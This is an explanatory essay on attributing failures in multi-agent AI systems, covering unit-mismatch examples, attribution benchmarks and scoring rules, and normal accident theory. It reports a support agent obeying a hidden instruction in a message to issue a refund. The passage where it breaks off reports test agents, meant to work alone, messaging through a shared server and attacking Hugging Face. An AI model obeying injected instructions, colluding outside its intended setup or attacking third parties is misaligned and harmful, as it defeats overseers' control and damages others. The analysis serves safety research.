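# Attributing failures in multi-agent AI systems to couplings, protocols and control loops

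## What does it mean to blame a connection instead of an agent?

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. It works in a loop, taking in the state of the task, reasoning about what to do, acting, and taking in the result. A multi-agent system is several of these programs exchanging messages on a task. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of such systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute their appeal to the difficulty one agent has in holding many different skills at once. A shop might use one agent to read customers' emails, another to look up orders and another to send money. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) draw on talks with insurers, financial firms, marketplaces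 and start-ups to report that few organisations yet link agents together on purpose. Coding tools that hand parts of a job to worker agents are an exception.

A trace is the ordered record of a run, and each step in it is one action or message by one agent. A handoff is the transfer of work, information or authority from one agent to the next. A protocol is the set of rules for what agents may send one another, in what form and order, and what it means. An interface between two agents includes the protocol and any assumptions about the other agent built into each agent's design, whether or not they are written down. Coupling is the broadest term and covers any dependence of one agent's behaviour on another's, whether through messages, a shared folder or a change one of them makes to the world.

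Failure attribution is the search for what caused a run to fail. Qi and colleagues describe the usual aim as finding the responsible agent and the decisive step, roughly the step whose correction would have saved the run. Often that is the right aim. *Maat* (2026), which presents a checker for handoffs, points out that a system can fail even though every agent in it looks reasonable. In one of its examples, however, an early agent invents a discount and a later agent puts it on an invoice. The later agent looks reasonable, but the early one made a mistake, and a good diagnosis would identify it.

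Other failures have no such starting point. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent applications, observes that several agents may finish their assigned work and still leave part of the user's request undone. Reid and colleagues go further and write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", which would mean that governance should target the whole system of interacting agents. This is too strong as a general claim, and they partly concede this when they say that many of the failures they cover are single-agent errors that spread. But the claim is right for some failures, and a small invented example shows why.

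### The cents and dollars case

An online shop has two agents. The intake agent reads refund requests and writes payment orders, and the payments agent reads the orders and sends the money. Different teams wrote the agents' specifications, and nobody compared them. The intake agent's specification requires amounts in cents, but the payments agent's defines every incoming amount as dollars. A customer asks for a $50 refund, which the shop's rules allow. The intake agent writes "5000", and the payments agent pays $5,000.

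An engineer who checks each agent's steps in the trace against that agent's specification finds nothing wrong. "5000" is the correct way to write $50 in cents, and $5,000 is the correct payment for an order of 5000 dollars. So the engineer starts making changes to the system.

| Intake agent writes | Payments agent reads | Message | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| cents | dollars | 5000 | $5,000 |
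| dollars | dollars | 50 | $50 |
| cents | cents | 5000 | $50 |
| dollars | cents | 50 | $0.50 |

Either team can fix the overpayment alone by changing its convention, but if both do, the next customer gets 50 cents. Both teams can also keep their conventions if the message states the unit, as in "5000 cents", and the receiver uses that unit instead of assuming one. The payment is then $50 in all four rows.

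A cleverer payments agent might have noticed the error if it could also see that the customer had returned a $50 pair of shoes. It could not have noticed from the message alone, because the text "5000" is the same whether the sender means $50 or $5,000, and the two call for different payments. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a preprint from the company Tote AI, proves the general result that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every state of the world that fits what it sees. If k such states call for entirely different actions, the best guess is right with probability 1/k.

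In Heng's illustration, which is close to the refund case, three agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches. The matching experiment uses version histories. Three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and a language model has to name the version now in force. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, not significantly better than the one in three expected by chance, whether it reasoned longer, split into roles or took votes. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. The poor scores follow from how Heng built the tasks, so they confirm the theorem more than they show how agents behave in ordinary use. The lesson for the refund case is that the repair is small once somebody knows which fact is missing.

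Real payment specifications come close to the same confusion. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for agents that pay on a user's behalf. Its *Payment Mandate* page defines a payment amount as a whole number of minor units, so 27999 means $279.99. The page also defines the upper and lower limits on a payment in cents, but its example maximum is 100.50, which looks very much like dollars. The budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one developer copied the examples and another followed the definitions, they could build agents that both follow the documentation but use amounts that differ by a factor of a hundred. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the checkout record for a pair of sneakers gives the price as 199.0, while the payment record for the same purchase gives 19900.

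These are oddities in documentation, and they don't show that a payment has gone wrong. Some such differences would also cause an obvious error. An earlier version of AP2 wrote $120 as 120.0 in a field named "value", but the current version names the field "amount", so a strict format check would reject a message from the wrong version. A difference can go undetected when the field name matches and the number parses. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, addresses this by requiring all amounts to be in minor units (UCP, 2026). UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) repeats the rule for the field that carries refunds.

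A structured message format would not have prevented the shop's refund failure by itself. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, which replace free text with fixed fields, and illustrate them with a travel request that omits the departure airport and cabin class. When the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. If the agent receives a form instead, it finds the two empty fields, stops and asks. In the refund case, no field is empty. A whole-number field called "amount" accepts 5000 under either convention, so the form helps only if its designers also specify the unit. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) reports that many agent protocols define a few basic fields but leave their use so open that different agents interpret the same field in different ways.

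### Changing one thing and running it again

The four rows of the refund table are a series of counterfactual tests. Each involves changing one thing, rerunning the system and comparing the outcomes. If the harm disappears, it depended on what was changed. Everything else has to stay fixed, and a single rerun proves little because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, apply the test to messages. They placed an interceptor between the agent that produces a message and the agent that uses it. The interceptor could drop, delay, duplicate or damage the message, but it did not touch the agents' reasoning or tools. Fault-free runs used the same interceptor, which passed every message on unchanged, so the two kinds of run differed in set-up only by the fault. The team also checked that each fault had reached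 its target and set aside runs that ended before it could.

Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault arrived, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete detection records, about a fifth gave no immediate signal of a problem. That share was 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message's content, since a message with a piece missing still parses. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so these figures describe what happens after a bad message but don't measure how often messages go bad in ordinary use.

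Changing one thing at a time can still mislead, because failures that involve two agents can arise in different ways. A joint failure happens only when two faults occur together, as when one agent puts a wrong account number in a payment order and the agent that should check the number fails to do so. An overdetermined failure has two faults, either of which is enough to cause it, as when two agents each email the same confidential file to the same outsider. In a mismatch failure, each agent meets its own specification but the specifications are incompatible, as with the cents and dollars.

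| | Change agent A only | Change agent B only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (wrong number, skipped check) | harm prevented | harm prevented | harm prevented |
| Overdetermined (file sent twice) | harm remains | harm remains | harm prevented |
| Mismatch (cents and dollars) | harm prevented | harm prevented | new harm, in reverse |

Someone who tests the agents singly will clear both senders of the confidential file, since stopping either one leaves the leak in place. The same person will get identical results for the wrong account number and for the refund, and may well conclude that the refund also involved two faulty agents. Only the run with both changes separates them. (The reversal in the last cell isn't inevitable. It happens because each team switches to the other's old convention without telling anyone; two teams that talked first would settle on one unit and be done.)

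### Cause, repair and answerability

The everyday word "blame" combines three questions: what caused the harm, what change would best prevent it, and who is answerable for it. When a single careless agent is involved, the three usually have the same answer, so the distinction is easy to miss. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) whose actions produced it. This definition covers much of both cause and answerability.

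In the refund case, the overpayment comes from the combination of two conventions. The intake agent writes amounts in cents, and the payments agent reads them as dollars. Either convention would be harmless if both agents used it.

The best place to repair a failure may not be the place that caused it. Zhou and colleagues caused failures by putting a fault into a message, then tested what else would have rescued the run. Changing to a flat workflow recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, mostly because the evidence could reach later agents by another path, while swapping the language model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also separates cause from repair, listing 20 failure modes with the layer where an intervention would most directly help each one. In one of them, an agent wrongly concludes that it lacks a capability because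 one route to the tool was blocked. Although the agent makes the mistake, the paper suggests repairing the harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls. The paper's choices of layer are suggestions, not measured results.

Rewriting one agent's specification is probably the quickest repair for the shop, but stating the unit in the message is better because it will still work when one of the teams changes its convention next year.

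Answerability applies to people and organisations, not to message formats, and depends on contracts, law and who had the authority to prevent the harm. AP2's documentation lists the candidates when an agent makes an incorrect payment: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer, the payment processor and whoever runs the orchestration layer. The protocol supplies signed records that payment networks can use as evidence when they work out liability, but it does not assign liability itself. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, including its actions and the guardrails around it. In the refund case, that rule makes two teams answerable. Each can show that its agent did what its specification required, and the rule leaves open who had the job of comparing the specifications.

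Researchers have proposed several forms for a diagnosis that blames a connection. A pairwise score, based on the Shapley values of game theory, measures how far the joint effect of two agents differs from the sum of their separate effects. A path in a graph shows which outputs fed into which later steps leading to the harm. A broken contract is a rule about a handoff that a message violated, or that the agents' designers needed but never wrote. An inadequate control structure is an arrangement of commands and feedback, people included, that could not keep the system safe. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can result from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. An unstable loop is a circuit of agents reacting to one another that amplifies a disturbance with each pass.

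## What goes wrong when a tool must name one agent and one step?

A failure-attribution tool usually returns an agent's name and a step number. This format comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which defined the task, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs labeled by experts, and tested whether language models could produce the same labels. Most later work keeps this definition or changes one clause of it, and when a failure involves two agents, that clause often determines which one is blamed.

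### The test for a decisive error

The definition assumes that agents take turns, with exactly one agent, i, acting at each time t. A run is therefore a single sequence of states and actions, and a function Z equals 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The notation includes every action but has no term for the agreement between two agents about what an action means.

To test a step, an analyst takes a failed run and replaces the action at time t with a correct one. Everything before t stays as it was. The actions after t may change too: Zhang and colleagues describe them as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If the changed run succeeds, the step was a decisive error. With τ for the original run and τ′ for the changed one:

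Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

Several steps in one run may pass this test. The rule then selects the earliest, the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

The invented discount from the previous section shows why this tie-break is sensible. The run succeeds if the discount is removed at its source or if the invoicing agent leaves it out, so both steps qualify. The tie-break picks the agent that invented the discount, which is where most engineers would start.

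The clause about later actions is too loose, though. Suppose an agent misspells a hotel's name at step 2, which does no harm, and another agent books the wrong flight at step 9. If we correct the spelling and then adjust every later action until it is correct, the flight will be right too. Read literally, this means step 2 passes the test, and it gets the blame because it is the earliest step that does. Zhang and colleagues can't have meant this, since they say that many mistakes don't lead to failure. But the formula can't be used to decide hard cases until someone specifies which later actions may change, and how.

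### The labels and the scores

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems answering questions from two public benchmarks that call for web research and tool use. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each a small team of agents built for one question, and they produced one run each, of at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. It produced the remaining 58 runs, some as long as 130 steps.

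Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the three discussed those until they agreed. Their written instructions differ from the formula. Where several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest. Where no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to "decide one single agent". The prompt that asked a language model to judge the whole log contained the same instruction, so neither the experts nor that model could answer that no agent was at fault.

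The first results were poor. Zhang and colleagues tried having GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first error, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that held the error. Reading the whole log at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct, and reading step by step was best at identifying the step, with 14.2% correct. These figures come from different methods, though they are often quoted together as one method's score. Both are averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the question. Averaged the same way, random guessing would get about 21% of agents and 12% of steps right, so the best step score was barely better than chance.

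Two methods do much better. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to map which steps depended on which, propose a culprit and check its neighbours. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, in which one model proposes an answer, three evaluators review it, and the first model is fine-tuned on their reviews.

| Method | Who&When runs | Correct answer supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
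|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 2025 methods | short | yes | 54.3% | 25.5% |
| Best of the 2025 methods | short | no | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Best of the 2025 methods | long | yes | 55.2% | 7.0% |
| Best of the 2025 methods | long | no | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| DCFA | short | yes | not reported | 53.2% |
| DCFA | long | yes | not reported | 24.1% |
| AgentLocate | short, held-out part | no | 69.1% | 38.1% |
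| AgentLocate | long, held-out part | no | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The rows can't be ranked cleanly. DCFA's figures cover all the runs but come from two models, DeepSeek-R1 for the short runs and GPT-5 for the long ones. AgentLocate's figures come from a small Qwen model. Judging by the percentages, its test sets held about 42 and 24 runs, so one run changes a score by two to four points. Its two figures for long runs also come from different reading modes.

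Still, even on runs of ten steps or fewer, the better method misses the labelled step nearly half the time when given the correct answer. One possible reason is that Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of Who&When cases can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They built their own benchmark of 220 failures that includes these inputs. Adding the inputs and system descriptions raised one method's accuracy from 54% to 66% for agents and from 17% to 30% for steps.

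Another possible reason is that models settle on an answer too early. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted a judge model to keep looking for evidence it hadn't yet read. On 50 very long runs, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 (1 is perfect). On the short runs in Who&When, the same prompting often made the judge change a right answer to a wrong one, because it had already read nearly everything. So too little searching can't explain the errors on short runs, some of which may be errors in the labels.

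### Three failures put through the test

The three kinds of two-agent failure from the previous section show where the trouble starts.

In the joint failure, the writer gives the wrong account number at step 4 and the checker skips its check at step 5. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, since the check would have caught the wrong number. Both steps therefore meet the tool's test for blame, and the tool picks the writer because it acted earlier. The checker may be the more useful answer, since a working check would also catch the next wrong number.

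In the overdetermined failure, the two agents email the confidential file at steps 3 and 7. The attribution depends on the clause about later actions. Under the Who&When wording, an analyst who corrects step 3 may also correct step 7, so the file stays private and step 3 passes the test. Correcting step 7 does not prevent the leak, because the earlier steps stay fixed and the file has already been sent. The first sender therefore gets all the blame, even though the second would have leaked the file anyway.

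Xia and colleagues changed the clause so that an oracle supplies the ideal action for one step and the agents then continue under the same policies as before. The misspelled hotel no longer qualifies as the decisive step, because correcting the name doesn't also correct the flight. But now neither email qualifies, because stopping either sender still leaves the other to send the file. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step only for runs where at least one step qualifies, yet their judge model must always return an agent and a step. It never performs the rerun, and instead infers from the trace what a rerun would have done.

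The cents and dollars case fits the test worst. The test requires a mistake and a correct action to replace it, but both agents followed their specifications, so no step qualifies under a strict reading. In practice, an analyst who knows that the customer should have received $50 will supply "50" as the correct message, and the rerun will succeed. The run would also have succeeded if the payments agent had read the order as cents, so the payments step passes the test too. The tie-break then selects the intake agent because it acted first.

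The intake agent was blamed only because it acted first. If the payments agent had opened a blank order in dollars and the intake agent had filled it in, the earliest qualifying step would belong to the payments agent, even though the two specifications would conflict in the same way.

### Running the step again

Both definitions require someone to say what the correct action would have been, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures a step's effect without that judgment. The software returns to a step, lets the same agent choose again from the same information, and runs everything after it forward. It does this many times, and because a language model's choices vary, some of the reruns may end well. The step's effect is the resulting drop in the share of bad outcomes.

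In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Sampling the decision again changes the outcome. A reader of the trace might instead blame the step that issued the refund, but the agent had already made the decision by then.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter only because a later, pivotal step was redrawn too. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a statistically clear effect, the last point at which redrawing could still make the run succeed. This is the opposite of the Who&When tie-break. In the example of the wrong account number, Shah's rule blames the agent that skipped the check instead of the agent that wrote the number.

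Single-step effects also have a problem with joint failures, which Shah demonstrates on a synthetic three-step system whose answer is known in advance. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, as they did in the run under study. The third step is irrelevant. If a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q, redrawing all the steps leaves a bad outcome with probability q², so the steps together account for 1 − q². Shah gives this total as 0.91, so q is 0.3.

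Redrawing the earlier of the two faulty steps, along with everything that follows it, cuts bad outcomes from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later one cuts them to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total of 0.91 to be explained. (These single-step figures follow from the set-up; Shah reports only that the effects add up to too much.) The method counts the same harm twice because it gives each step nearly full credit for an improvement that redrawing either one could have produced.

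Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, which here averages a step's effect over all the orders in which the steps can be held as they originally happened. It gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about zero, and the scores summed to 0.909. This result is a good check on the arithmetic, but it comes from a toy system and is no evidence about real agents. An engineer also couldn't tell from the scores that repairing either faulty step was enough, because two independent faults that each added 0.45 to the risk of harm would get nearly the same scores.

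This method fails on the cents and dollars case in a new way. If the intake agent chooses again, it still writes "5000" because its specification says to, and if the payments agent chooses again, it still pays $5,000. No redraw changes the outcome, so every single-step effect and every Shapley score over steps is zero. Redrawing finds choices that could have gone differently, and two agents that reliably follow their instructions make no such choices. Shah's software can also force a chosen action, and forcing the message "50" would correct the payment, but an engineer who thinks to try that already suspects a problem with the unit.

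### Different rules, different culprits

Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to verify it, the run is recoverable until the verifier misses the error, so the rule assigns the failure to the verifier. Their annotators applied the rule fairly consistently. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. This agreement shows that people can follow the rule but doesn't establish that it identifies the right agent or step.

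Xia and colleagues, by contrast, treat blaming the verifier as a typical error. They found that verification and web-search agents were repeatedly among those the tools most often blamed wrongly, and they suggest that this happens because earlier mistakes first become visible there. These agents were also among the most common true culprits in the human labels. A judge that blames the verifier might therefore be marked wrong on one benchmark and right on the other for the same kind of failure.

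When no single correction would save a run, DCFA selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When run, three agents had to find a character missing from a piece of code in an obscure programming language. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. The team answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not enough, so DCFA chose step 12.

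DCFA's attribution also depends on how it measures "most". It corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the run and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. For the file that two agents sent, correcting the first email adds no improvement because the second still goes out. Correcting the second email then stops the leak, so that step gets all the credit.

These papers' definitions imply the verdicts in the table below, though none of the papers tested the three invented failures. The verdicts for Shah's rule assume that an agent that made a mistake would sometimes do better on a second try.

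| Rule for choosing the step | Wrong number, skipped check | File sent twice | Cents and dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that saves the run, later steps corrected too (Who&When) | writer | first sender | intake agent |
| Earliest correction that saves the run, later agents unchanged (AgentLocate) | writer | no step | intake agent, if the ideal message is "50" |
| Latest step where choosing again helps (Causal Agent Replay) | checker | first sender | no step |
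| Earliest step after which failure is certain (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*) | checker | first sender | intake agent |
| Largest gain as corrections accumulate (DCFA) | writer | second sender | intake agent |

For each kind of failure, the rules give at least two different answers. In the last column, no rule gives the answer an engineer would want, which is that the two specifications disagree about the unit. The fourth rule comes closest. If both agents must follow their specifications, the overpayment is already certain when the customer's email arrives, before either agent acts, but the definition considers only steps that agents took.

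Human experts disagree about which step caused a failure even when they work from the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three annotators with professional experience of AI systems to each mark every step in 289 runs, without suggesting what a good run would look like. The annotators disagreed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts that they start by writing code, so the two mark different steps even though both expectations are reasonable.

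The same team concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are, because scoring against a single label marks other sensible answers wrong. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of what the experts had said. I expect some of this overlap comes from the scoring alone, since more guesses and more acceptable answers make a match more likely. Chen and colleagues' result with fuller traces also suggests missing evidence explains part of the low scores.

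In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recorded where the earliest fault that led to failure entered each of 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. The median was 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault entered before the step that human experts had labelled. A language model did the annotating, with only medium confidence in more than half the runs, so the exact count is uncertain. The experts may still have been right, because the step where an error enters can differ from the step whose correction would save the run, and someone asking "where it went wrong" could mean either.

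A second result from the same study does not depend on annotators' judgement. A text search of the raw logs showed that 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of these runs with the human labels, and in 21 of them the label names an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a mistake, and some of these runs might have failed even if the filter had not intervened. But a developer who acted on the label would leave the harness unfixed, and it would issue another answer that no agent had written the next time the filter stopped the orchestrator.

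### What the single label is good for

The reasons for naming one agent and one step are mostly practical. A developer with limited time to debug a failed run needs a place to start, and a step number provides one. A fixed answer is also much easier to mark right or wrong than a paragraph of diagnosis, which lets researchers compare methods.

A label that names one agent and one step is often right. When one agent invents a discount or misreads a web page and the others proceed from that error, the failure can be traced to a single agent and step. Even where individual labels are unreliable, totals across many runs can help. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the human experts. A team using any of these methods to decide which agent to improve first would have chosen the same one.

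However, totals cancel out errors only when the errors are in different directions. If the shop processes a thousand refunds, the earliest-step rule assigns the fault to the intake agent a thousand times, and the total looks like overwhelming evidence against that agent.

For a shop with two agents, the advice may be enough. The intake team switches to dollars, and the next customer gets $50. But the label gives the team no reason to check which other agents read its orders. A bookkeeping agent that correctly expects cents would start recording $50 refunds as 50 cents.

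Critics of the single label tend to treat two complaints as one. One is that several answers can be reasonable. The disagreement among In and colleagues' experts supports this, as do the conflicting rules for the skipped check. A fairly simple remedy is for the tool to return several steps or state the rule it used to choose one. In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them as faulty, so that a developer can start with those every expert marked.

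The other complaint is that the cause may not be a step at all, and listing more steps doesn't address that. Suppose three experts annotate the refund trace as In and colleagues ask, writing down the ideal action for each step they consider faulty. One expert marks the intake step and writes "send 50". Another marks the payments step and writes "read the amount as cents". Both fixes are reasonable, and either alone would have prevented this failure. But if a developer makes both, intake sends 50, payments reads it as cents, and the next customer receives 50 cents.

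The content-filter crashes fall between the two complaints. The harness isn't an agent, so a label that must name an agent can't name it, but it is one component with one fault. A longer list of possible fault locations would cover it. Raj and colleagues use such a list, made up of the model, the harness, the environment and the grader that scores the run. They argue that naming the right one shows which repair is needed, such as training the model further or redesigning the harness. The refund would need a different kind of entry, one that names two specifications and the point on which they conflict.

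It is hard to tell from these datasets how often real failures are of that kind. Who&When can't be used to count them, because its experts had to choose an agent whatever they found. The 95 runs give a rough idea. Wang and colleagues traced 71 of them to faults in task and knowledge state (such as plans, goals and evidence) and only 11 to coordination state (messages, delegation and handoff records). Some of those 11 may be one agent's mistake about who should do what. On the other hand, most of the runs come from two research systems answering benchmark questions, where two teams have little chance to write conflicting specifications without comparing them.

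## Can a system do harm when no part of it has failed?

Accident researchers faced this question decades before anyone built AI agents. In 1979, much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators got the blame for cutting back the flow of cooling water, although their training had taught them to do that. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from the way a system's parts interact, so replacing the operators would not prevent the next one.

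### Two kinds of accident

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one part fails and the damage may spread. In a system accident, two or more perhaps small failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training did not cover. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in certain systems, even if they are rare. He thought component failure accidents were far more common, and preventable.

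A normal accident therefore involves faults. Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators' trained response made matters worse. The accident is closer to the example of the wrong account number and the skipped check than to the example of cents and dollars.

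Two properties decide how exposed a system is. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. A failure halfway along an assembly line won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, which gives a fault a way back upstream. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack and no time to pause. Perrow combined the two properties in a chart, with examples in each cell:

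| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dam | nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | post office | university |

Perrow expected system accidents where parts interact in surprising ways and there is little room for delay or substitution, because failures then spread faster than operators can make sense of them. Engineers may be unable to stop a dam failure, but they can understand what is happening. A university has many surprising interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

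The refund system belongs in the same cell of Perrow's grid as the dam. It is about as linear as a system can be, because one message passes in one direction between two agents, and it is tightly coupled, because the money leaves as soon as the order arrives. Perrow would look for a broken component in such a system, but neither agent is broken. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, whereas components that all work can also interact unsafely. Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a problem of control, allows for such interactions.

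Perrow could reply that design counts as a part in his theory, and that the shop's design was faulty. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation case, also suggests that an interface can count as a part. On that view, the agreement about units was a part of the shop, and it failed because nobody wrote it. So whether a system can do harm when no part has failed depends partly on what is listed as a part. This matters in practice because people inspect the parts they list, and neither team listed the agreement.

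### When a safeguard adds a fault

Perrow argued that backups and alarms, the usual remedies for an unreliable part, also add parts and links, and so create new ways for failures to combine. Dulac and colleagues give an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

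Dulac and colleagues accept the argument about redundancy but find Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. For example, they can shape a pair of connectors so that a technician can't join the wrong wires. Stating the unit in the refund message would similarly help prevent a unit mix-up at the shop. A third agent that checks every payment would be a redundant safeguard with its own assumption about units.

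The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, but he doubted that their owners would accept the loss of efficiency.

### How well does the theory hold up?

The two properties are hard to measure. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the concepts are too poorly defined to settle which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few anyway. Sammarco tried to measure complexity in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, calculating 15 measures from a model of a computer system's requirements. Five of them correlated with the outcomes under study, and the system became less predictable, observable and usable as complexity rose.

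Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American oil refineries over five years and found a statistically significant relationship between their reliability and the resources available to them. Wolf treats resources as a factor associated with coupling, presumably because a plant with spare resources has more slack. But such a plant may also maintain its equipment better and so have fewer ordinary component failures. The result is therefore consistent with normal accident theory but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

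The inevitability of normal accidents is even harder to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without a normal accident can't rule out a future one. An inevitable accident may also matter little if it takes ten thousand years to happen. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report this argument from Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait is longer than the life of the system.

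That reply is reasonable for one plant but weak when there are many. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, independent of other years and plants. Over 40 years its chance is about 0.4%, which its owner might reasonably accept. For 400 such plants over the same period, the chance of at least one accident is about 80%. Software that runs in thousands of copies is more like the 400 plants, although copies of one program can fail together, so their risks aren't independent.

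The most direct challenge came from research on high-reliability organizations, which operate dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied cases such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes the habits they found. These organizations study near misses and become more vigilant during quiet periods. They consider several interpretations of an event, keep some people constantly aware of the whole operation, practice improvising, and let anyone halt the work.

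Dulac and colleagues reply that the safe systems in these studies were not both complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers split the airspace into sectors, kept aircraft far apart and strictly limited handoffs between sectors. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, officers can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that such organizations have nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which suggests that those operations are not interactively complex.

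This defense seems right for air traffic control, because anyone can see the separation in the design without looking at the accident record. But it is risky as a general defense, because if Perrow's supporters can reclassify every safe system as simple or loosely coupled after the fact, no safety record could count against the theory. To test the theory, they need a measure of complexity and coupling that doesn't depend on whether an accident happened.

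### From power plants to AI agents

Maas (2018), Bianchi and colleagues (2023), and Williams and Yampolskiy have all applied the theory to AI. Williams and Yampolskiy expect normal accidents to increase as AI components make systems harder for their operators to understand. Their framework examines the properties of a system near an accident instead of seeking a root cause, so it is useful for deciding where to be careful but not for diagnosing one failed run.

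Later work examines the companies that build the systems. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI developer can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because each success makes the next risk look acceptable. They explain Three Mile Island in the same way, as the result of years of informal workarounds, and see this explanation as complementing Perrow's.

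It isn't clear whether anyone has measured the complexity or coupling, in Perrow's sense, of a team of language-model agents. A measure like Sammarco's starts from written requirements, so it could miss links that agents form outside them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software server. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

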